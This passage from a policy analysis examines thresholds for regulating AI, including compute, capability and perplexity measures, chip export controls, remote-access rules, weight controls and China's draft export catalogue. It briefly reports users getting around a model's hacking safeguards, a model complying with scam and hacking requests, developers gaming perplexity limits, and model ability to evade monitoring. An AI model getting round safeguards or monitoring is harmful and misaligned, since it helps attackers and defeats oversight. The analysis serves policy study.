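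The benchmarks would cover hardware and data as well as models. A chip maker seeking an export licence would have to lend the new chip for testing, and owners of large private datasets would have to provide a sample. Researchers would then build the best systems they could with these resources. If they found that a dangerous task could be done on cheaper chips than before, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds at once.

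Gupta and Reddie propose that the National AI Research Resource, a government programme that gives researchers computing power, host the tests in a secure facility cut off from the internet. CAISI, the government centre that tested Kimi K3, would design the benchmarks. They want independent researchers and civil society involved in oversight, so that the large AI companies can't define "security" to suit themselves. This arrangement is workable for cyber capabilities, where CAISI already does similar tests. Biology is harder, since evaluators can't safely make a dangerous design to see whether it works. The proposal also asks researchers to build the most capable harmful systems they can, and those systems would be worth stealing.

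A bigger problem is testing systems that evaluators don't know exist. Gupta and Reddie would require anyone who wants to deploy or export an advanced capability to show that it doesn't materially raise the risk. Someone who retrains a free model at home will not apply for approval, and the people behind the Zhousidun dataset didn't submit it to anyone either. Evaluators can partly get around this by building the likely system themselves, as Gupta and colleagues did. They would then know what is possible with public data and a given chip, which is enough to inform a hardware rule even without knowing anything about a particular attacker.

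### Why a lower line doesn't help

The proposal has a problem if the tests show, as Gupta and Reddie expect, that modest hardware is enough for dangerous tasks. Their leading example of dangerous AI is the tiny models that Ukraine's military uses, which run on small Nvidia computers. A rule that restricts the hardware needed for the dangerous task would have to restrict computers of that class, which are also useful in ordinary robots and cameras. Harmful and ordinary jobs can need similar amounts of computing, as Puri's estimates showed for fraud and propaganda, so a limit on chip performance can't separate them.

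A lower threshold on training compute would work no better. Suppose a drone-vision model takes a day to train on a gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a threshold of 10²⁶ is about 11 million times as high. A threshold low enough to cover the model would also cover any student project that ran a gaming card at full load for a day. It would still miss people who download a finished model, because they don't train anything.

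Lowering the threshold only partway, say to 10²⁴ operations, would cover many more organisations but still miss small systems such as those used for drones and voice cloning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of about 16 million in the world. Google and Meta held much of the rest, but a lower threshold would increasingly affect cloud customers, universities and companies in other industries. It could still help track general-purpose models, which need less compute each year.

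### Capability thresholds and the developers who apply them

The leading AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and commits to adding safeguards if the model has it or if the tests can't rule it out. Anthropic added such safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Some thresholds concern effects that no single test can measure. According to the consultancy SmarterX, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress.

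This approach measures something more relevant than compute, but it works only where someone tests. The company chooses the test, runs it and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many concluded it didn't. When a company publishes its risk evaluation, outsiders with access to the model can check it by repeating it. A university group that releases a protein-design tool usually has no framework, and neither does someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

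State laws now require large developers to have such frameworks, but only above 10²⁶ operations, so the capability thresholds in American law apply only once a compute threshold is met. OpenAI appears to want to go further. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written on the company's behalf, calls for mandatory national rules based on capability. Three months earlier, however, OpenAI had proposed a federal framework that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, would have written the state laws, with their compute threshold, into federal law.

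Lawmakers would also have to decide which capabilities matter. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, proposes concentrating on those that let people do things that were previously impossible or that only a few well-resourced groups could do. Examples include bioweapon development and cyberattacks that run without human direction. Frazier would leave deepfakes mostly to existing law, because they make an old kind of deception cheaper and more convincing.

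This is a sensible priority for export controls, whose stated purposes don't include ordinary fraud, but it is less reliable as a general test of danger. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, so making an old crime much cheaper can do more damage than making a new one barely possible. The distinction is also hard to draw, and Frazier admits that reasonable people could disagree about which side AI's effects on privacy belong on.

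### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that falls between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, then over n tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n.

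A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI.

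OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea a week later. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

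Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it usually falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of operations. But it is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 120, a model that splits the passage into 150 tokens averages 0.8 per token, while one that splits it into 200 averages 0.6. Measuring per character on a shared text would mostly remove this difference, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a neutral third party could assemble such a text fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

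Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A developer could train a capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. Inspectors would spot this trick at once, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one part of a larger agreement, if a competent outsider judges compliance.

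In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan welcomes the proposal but objects that perplexity measures only the first stage of training and so misses the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). A perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Kaplan also thinks that companies could worsen their scores on purpose with almost no downside. A limit on the first stage would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

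Some independent evidence supports the objection about later training. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, at a fixed perplexity, the capabilities of open-weight reasoning models rise 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval, 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, a perplexity limit could slow progress by at most about half.

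Both companies are concerned with how fast the most advanced models should improve, which is a separate problem from misuse of modest AI. A ceiling on how well frontier models may predict text would not restrict a home user's chatbot, which predicts text less well, or a drone-vision model, which doesn't predict text at all.

### Three systems

Expected harm is the quantity a regulator ultimately cares about, but it makes a poor legal line, because no one can look it up for a particular system. It is more useful for deciding how much burden a rule is worth, as in the invented example of the two lines. The three measures perform very differently on a small drone-vision model, a biological design model and a large general-purpose model:

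| System | Compute | Capability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-vision model | far below every line | testable, but results vary with conditions | depends mostly on who uses it |
| Biological design model | may fall below even 10²³ | experts can rate it, but a full test is too dangerous | a tiny, unknown chance of enormous harm |
| Large general-purpose model | close to the lines, on either side | the best-developed tests | depends heavily on who has access |

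A compute threshold fails completely for the drone-vision model. A capability test does better but needs a realistic setting, since the warship detector did much worse in simulation than on internet pictures. Even a good test measures only part of the danger, because the danger also depends on who uses the model. It may be valuable to an army with thousands of drones and a jammed radio link, but past cases involving lone plotters show no sign that AI has mattered. A rule about the user or the intended use would fit this case better than any threshold on the model.

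For the biological model, expected harm alone is too uncertain to determine how much oversight is justified. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, and the tool adds between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 to its yearly chance, the added expected harm is between $10,000 and $10 million a year. That range could justify anything from almost no paperwork to a serious review. An expert rating of the tool's capabilities, like the one in RAND's index, is the most practical trigger here. It costs little, doesn't require anyone to make anything dangerous, and can identify a small tool that falls below a compute threshold.

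Compute thresholds work best for large general models, which their supporters had in mind. Even for these models, compute is becoming a worse guide, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Capability tests such as the simulated network attack can show what the finished model does, and regulators can still use a compute threshold to decide which developers to ask for results. Neither measure accounts for how a model is distributed. By Anterola and colleagues' rough estimates, a model that anyone could download would add hundreds of times as much harm as the same model restricted to vetted customers. Its training compute and test scores would be identical in both cases, so a rule based only on them would treat the two releases alike.

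## Export controls on chips and computing power

American export controls set thresholds for hardware, while state laws and the EU's AI Act set them for the number of operations used to train a model. The export controls apply to chips above certain speeds and, since November 2026, to large amounts of computing power that data centres abroad supply to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The argument's fourth premise, that present controls don't reach the harm modest AI can do, depends on how these thresholds compare with the computers needed to cause that harm.

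### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's top speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it handles shorter numbers, which are easier to process. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

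A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It brings in smaller chips that are slow individually but efficient enough for a buyer to combine in large numbers. Taken together, the lines cover a data-centre chip if it has any of these:

- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

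Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall under the controls only if their TPP is 4,800 or more, and even then an exporter may qualify for a licence exception. A separate rule covers the fast memory that AI chips use.

Nvidia's published peak speeds give these approximate values:

| Chip | Main use | TPP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | robots and drones | 1,100 | below every line |
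| V100 (2017) | data centres | 2,000 | density of about 2.5, so not covered |
| H20 | data centres in China | 2,370 | just under 2,400, with a density of about 2.9 |
| RTX 5090 | gaming | 6,700 | over 4,800, but may qualify for the exception |
| H100 and H200 | data centres | 15,800 | covered |
| B200 | data centres | 36,000 | covered |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the thresholds were known, and deliberately kept it below them. TPP also leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, three Chinese companies ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. Measured by TPP, that many H20s equal about 195,000 H100s. A threshold for individual chips therefore did little to limit the total computing power a rich buyer could order, and in April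 2025 the US government imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20.

### From the first rule to the H200

The controls date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave China's effort to modernise its military as the reason for them, and also restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers. The first threshold for chips depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia sold versions in China with slower connections. A year later, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that threshold with simpler ones, which are the basis of the thresholds described above.

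Policy then loosened for some fast chips. The US government was to receive 25% of the proceeds from the H200 sales to China announced in December 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The move to case-by-case review in January 2026 applied only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 but not the B200. The Bureau of Industry and Security also required that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half the number that American customers receive, that an independent American laboratory test the chips, and that the buyer screen anyone who uses them remotely.

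These sales have since stopped, at least for now. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. The company then said it was no longer shipping these chips and didn't explain why. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese policy may therefore now limit these sales more than American licensing does.

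### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a controlled chip could rent one in another country. The Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, used a data centre in Norway in this way through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to Morales's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026). Two thousand B200s have a combined TPP of about 72 million.

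The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public can still comment. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't mean the controlled systems surpass people.

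A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Officials will consider each application individually.

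*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected buildings. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later starts to provide that much computing power to one of these companies. Centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

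The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because the Bureau says they "do not pose the same national security threat". This may exempt some of ByteDance's work, since TikTok depends on recommendations. The same chips can rank videos or train a chatbot, so the exemption depends on how they are used and will be hard to enforce unless data centres can tell what their customers are running.

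Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller files reports. Factories that make chips for foreign designers have to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives some designers fewer ways to help them do so.

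The Bureau's stated concerns include several of the dangers that people attribute to modest AI. It warns that advanced models could help in "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons", and also mentions cyberattacks and "weaponized disinformation". But it connects these dangers with access to large amounts of computing power and, in line with that view, chose to limit what data centres supply to foreign companies.

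### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

At 15,800 TPP each, it takes about 760 H100s to reach the line:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

By the standards of leading AI companies this is a small cluster. At 16 bits per number, its peak speed is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that, which is a fairly typical share, the cluster would take this long to train three models:

| Model | Training operations | Time |
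|---|---|---|
| Laptop chatbot with 8 billion parameters | 7 × 10²³ | about 4 weeks |
| DeepSeek R1, first stage | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 4 months |
| Model at the American legal threshold | 10²⁶ | over 10 years |

A Chinese company that rents just under the limit can't train a model of 10²⁶ operations in any useful time, but it could train a small chatbot every month and publish the weights for anyone to download. The limit also applies only within one data centre or a linked group. Copies of a finished model can run in separate places without exchanging data, so the rule probably constrains large training runs more than the use of small models.

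The amounts needed for the fraud and propaganda campaigns in Puri's study are far lower. Ten V100s covered even the largest version of every campaign, and their combined TPP is about 20,000. The line for remote access is

12,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 600

times as high. Three RTX 5090 gaming cards have about the same TPP as the ten V100s. The comparison is rough because TPP measures peak speed, and real programs run well below it, but no plausible correction would close a 600-fold gap. Besides, the V100 falls outside the chip lines, so the new rule wouldn't apply to it in any number.

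As with training compute, lowering the threshold wouldn't help. If it were 20,000 TPP, a data centre would need a licence to rent just two H100s to a Chinese-owned business, but a fraudster using a home computer would be unaffected.

Other features of the controls are also better suited to restricting large buyers than individuals. They depend on where a company has its headquarters, what a data centre supplies and how many chips a product's maker ships. These checks make sense when the concern is a state programme that needs thousands of chips. They would not help officials find one person misusing one computer, and the Bureau did not give that as a purpose of the rule.

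### Gaming cards

The most powerful consumer computers contain chips with a TPP above 4,800. The RTX 5090 exceeds that figure by about 40%. Whether one can legally be exported to China depends on the exception for chips not meant for data centres, which the Bureau can refuse. That exception matters mainly to companies that want to assemble many cards, and the best study of the problem is about those companies.

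In a study of consumer graphics chips, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort to stockpile gaming cards might obtain hundreds of thousands, or even millions, over ten years. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. News reports already described Chinese workshops rebuilding gaming cards with more memory or in shapes that fit into servers.

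IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as the cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. It thought a stockpile of the cards would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the frontier. The stockpile would also provide at most a fifth as much computing power as IAPS expected from China's own AI chips, so Chinese companies might not build one if domestic production went well. The study predates GPT-5 and its forecasts about particular models are out of date, but the cards are probably still slower for large training runs.

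Better rules and enforcement could reduce the stockpile by about a factor of three. That would matter to a company that wanted a million cards, but roughly 300,000 would still get through, so the reduction would hardly affect someone who wanted only one.

IAPS nevertheless advised the government to keep treating gaming and data-centre chips differently for the time being. It knew of no purely technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around, and the H20 shows how closely they can design a chip to fit a numerical limit. The drawback is that the rules depend partly on how a company markets its product, which is a poor guide to what a buyer will do with it. IAPS therefore suggested that the Bureau refuse the exception to blacklisted organisations and to any future gaming chip that turns out to be very good for large AI projects.

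### Small processors in Russian weapons

The small processors in robots and drones are even further below the chip thresholds. A Jetson AGX Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, less than a quarter of the 4,800 at which the controls begin for chips not meant for data centres. Its successor, Jetson Thor, has a TPP of about 4,100. If these processors keep improving, the next generation may reach the threshold, although recognising vehicles in a video doesn't require that much speed.

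Russia is a test of what happens when governments try to control such processors anyway. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have restricted most sales of electronics to Russia, including chips far too slow to meet the general export-control thresholds. Nvidia stopped selling there directly in March 2022, according to a lawyer's newsletter, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026).

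Nvidia hardware kept reaching Russia through other sellers. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) describes an investigation by Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, which examined customs records from February 2022 onwards. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) notes that more than 300 companies had sent Nvidia products to Russia, most of them only once. Blacklisting a company after its only shipment therefore achieves very little.

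The $108 million covers nearly five years and all kinds of Nvidia hardware. It is less than a twentieth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter. That is a small sum for large-scale training, and the sanctions may well have kept Russia from building big data centres with these chips. But weapons need much less, and at a hypothetical price of $500 per small module, 1% of the money would buy more than 2,000 of them.

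Some modules have reached weapons factories. In August 2026, the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced that specialists had found a Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, and said the module may indicate the use of AI. This is good evidence that modules got past the sanctions, but it doesn't show what the module did or whether it made the missile more accurate.

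Ukraine publishes a database of the foreign parts it finds. It held 5,816 parts from 202 weapon systems in August, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. By 13 November it had 6,377 records from 214 systems. Jackson counts nine records for Nvidia, in several types of drone as well as the missile. The growth doesn't prove that more parts are getting through, since investigators keep examining more wreckage. The number of copies of a part that Russia has obtained also can't be determined from a single record.

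Such lists help officials and manufacturers trace suppliers, but they can't show what Russia would have bought without sanctions. The sanctions clearly haven't stopped the supply, though having to use middlemen probably raised Russia's costs and caused delays. Neither the customs records nor the database measures those effects, so neither can establish that the sanctions achieved nothing.

Enforcement is more practical for large deals. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a company suspected of sending advanced AI chips to China, on its Entity List along with six affiliates. Suppliers generally need a licence to sell controlled goods to listed organisations. But slower chips may still get through, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026).

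A small group's purchases would be harder to stop than Russia's. Investigators could trace part of Russia's supply because hundreds of shipments crossed a border and left customs records. Someone who needs a single module or gaming card can buy it from an ordinary shop, and if the shop is in the same country, the sale isn't an export.

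## Export controls on models, equipment and end uses

Governments can restrict more than chips. They can require a licence to export a model's weights or to let foreigners use a hosted model, and they can control the drones and laboratory equipment that people might use with AI. They can also control an ordinary product if the seller knows that the buyer wants it for a weapon. Some of these controls have no performance threshold, so in principle they could cover modest AI, which here means models that run on a home computer or on a small processor in a drone.

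### Model weights

The US government came closest to controlling model weights with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that limited remote access to chips, and noted that nobody had ever enforced it.

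Enforcing the rule would have made no difference to modest AI. Its threshold was about 140 times the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter laptop model. The rule also did not cover open-weight models, the kind people run at home.

That exemption follows a general principle of export law. American regulations exclude published software and information. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, explains that software "in the public domain" is also generally exempt under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, writes in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that such exemptions exist because controls on widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate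 research and public debate.

Congress could remove the exemption, but a licensing system for published weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system even so. Another commentary in Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful.

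People also disagree about whether anyone could enforce a ban. An article in Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. The article compares this argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison is partly fair, because a ban can reduce harm without stopping everyone, and some people would give up if a model became hard to find. But weights, unlike guns, can be easily copied, so a single surviving copy can supply everyone who wants the model.

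A government therefore has a much better chance of controlling weights before publication, provided that the developer is within its reach. Moonshot AI is outside Washington's reach. The company announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). The release reopened a debate in Washington about restricting open-weight models the way the government already restricts chips, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group.

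If the US government stopped only American companies from publishing weights, people could still download foreign models, some of which have weaker safeguards. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But weak safeguards matter less in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

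### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The concern was reportedly that users could get around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with hacking.

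The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials tell one company, in confidence, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Officials can act quickly because they can send one without first setting a performance threshold or adding an entry to the control list. But the legal basis for this letter was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet applied the order to foreign nationals of every country. The department also cited a law that allows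 interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

#### Is access an export?

If Anthropic gave a foreigner a model's weights, that would probably count as an export. A person who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, and lawyers disagree about whether providing those is also an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the government has to rely on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as sending it to that person's home country.

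The Harvard Law Review essay argues that access to a chatbot isn't a release. In 2016 the Bureau explained that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. A Claude user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau had also treated cloud computing, which is similar, as a service outside the regulations.

The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities from its answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

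The answers could themselves be controlled items, however. Khawam argues in the Just Security article that American rules define controlled technical information by its content, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Each model produced information that would probably fall under the export rules for weapons in at least one category, though nobody checked the information by building anything. Khawam concludes that the company providing a closed model is the exporter of such answers, even if a user tricked the model into giving them.

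This argument could justify controls on particular answers, but it gives the June order little support, because the order covered two whole models and all their uses. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. The department lifted the order a week later, which ended the shutdown but left the legal question unsettled.

According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. Some observers attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals, but officials didn't confirm this.

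#### Restricting one model among several

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the government was worried about. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Michael Aaron Cody similarly argues in the opinion article *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the order did little for security while GPT-5.5 remained available.

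How much such an order achieves depends on the best substitute. For an attacker who switches models,

fall in the chance of success = chance with the restricted model − chance with the best substitute.

In the simulated network attack described earlier, Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, succeeded in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. If those rates held for real attacks, which they probably don't, having to switch from Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5 would cut an attacker's chance of success from 60% to 20%. Switching would make no difference on a simpler task that both models can do. Cody is therefore right about simple tasks but too dismissive of harder ones.

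Even a large advantage doesn't last. By December an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was completing simulated attacks about as often as Mythos 5. If the June order had stayed in force, it would have kept that level of ability from foreigners for about six months. Such a delay can help if defenders use the time to repair software. But the order initially took the models away from defenders too. The government let some trusted defenders use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the remaining restrictions.

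R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability, or only determines who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Many people already use other providers. A Lawfare article reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The figure shows that substitutes are easy to find, though it doesn't describe AI use in general, because OpenRouter's customers are probably unusually willing to switch.

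The department could name a small hosted model in a letter as easily as a large one, but substitutes for modest AI are widely available. Anyone who lost access could download a similar model and run it at home, where no provider can check the user's nationality.

### China's draft catalogue

Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, so Chinese export rules could affect the supply of these models more than American rules. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern large AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

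The draft restricts a large model if it reaches 10²⁶ operations of training compute or 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 32 of the gaming cards described earlier. Because the top-ten criterion moves with the frontier, it catches a leading model that took little compute to train, which fixed thresholds can miss, but it can never apply to a model far behind the frontier.

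The exceptions make the draft even less applicable to modest AI. 商务部 excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This would exempt Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters put it well over the size limit, because its weights are already public. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the ministry's explanation of the other exceptions. Developers who want to publish a restricted technology as open source would get a licence automatically. They would not need a licence for the model technology to let foreigners use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This is nearly the opposite of the position the US government took in June. The same exclusion covers lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

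The ministries also plan to remove technologies that are no longer advanced from the catalogue, according to a ministry spokesperson in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A model may therefore leave the catalogue around the time its capabilities reach home computers.

Small models are more likely to fall under the draft's entries on cyber tools, which are based on function rather than size. The draft would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. 谢 and 黄 quote the spokesperson's warning that such tools could endanger national security if non-state groups obtained them. This warning is much closer to the concern about modest AI than the rules on large models are. But the exclusion for public technology applies here too, and it is hard to separate attackers' tools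 from defenders'. Cody recalls that the Wassenaar countries added "intrusion software" to their lists in 2013, in terms so vague that they also covered legitimate security testing. After researchers and companies protested, the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule to implement the controls.

The public could comment on the Chinese draft until 15 November. From the day of the announcement until the final revision takes effect, exporters can still transfer the listed technologies abroad, but they must first register and state the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

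### Drones and laboratory equipment

Since governments can't recall a published model, they might do better to control the equipment needed to turn its output into physical harm. Several international groups coordinate such controls. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers long-range drones as well as missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers some other drones with military uses. Both groups' control lists specify drones by properties such as range and endurance, and most hobby drones fall outside the lists.

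National rules can go further. In June 2026 China added ten American organisations, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, to its export control list, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). In August it tightened controls on exports of drone-related dual-use goods to the United States, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade digest from the city of Shenzhen. The Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) describes the August measure as retaliation for American restrictions, including a near-total ban on importing and selling new foreign-made drones.

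These measures are part of a trade dispute between two governments, and they mainly affect large buyers. A shortage of Chinese parts could seriously hurt an army that needs 50,000 drones a month, but a lone attacker needs only one and can buy it in a shop. Groups such as the Islamic State fall in between. The Islamic State bought drones through front companies, so stricter checks on bulk orders might have slowed it down.

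#### When a small model counts as part of a weapon

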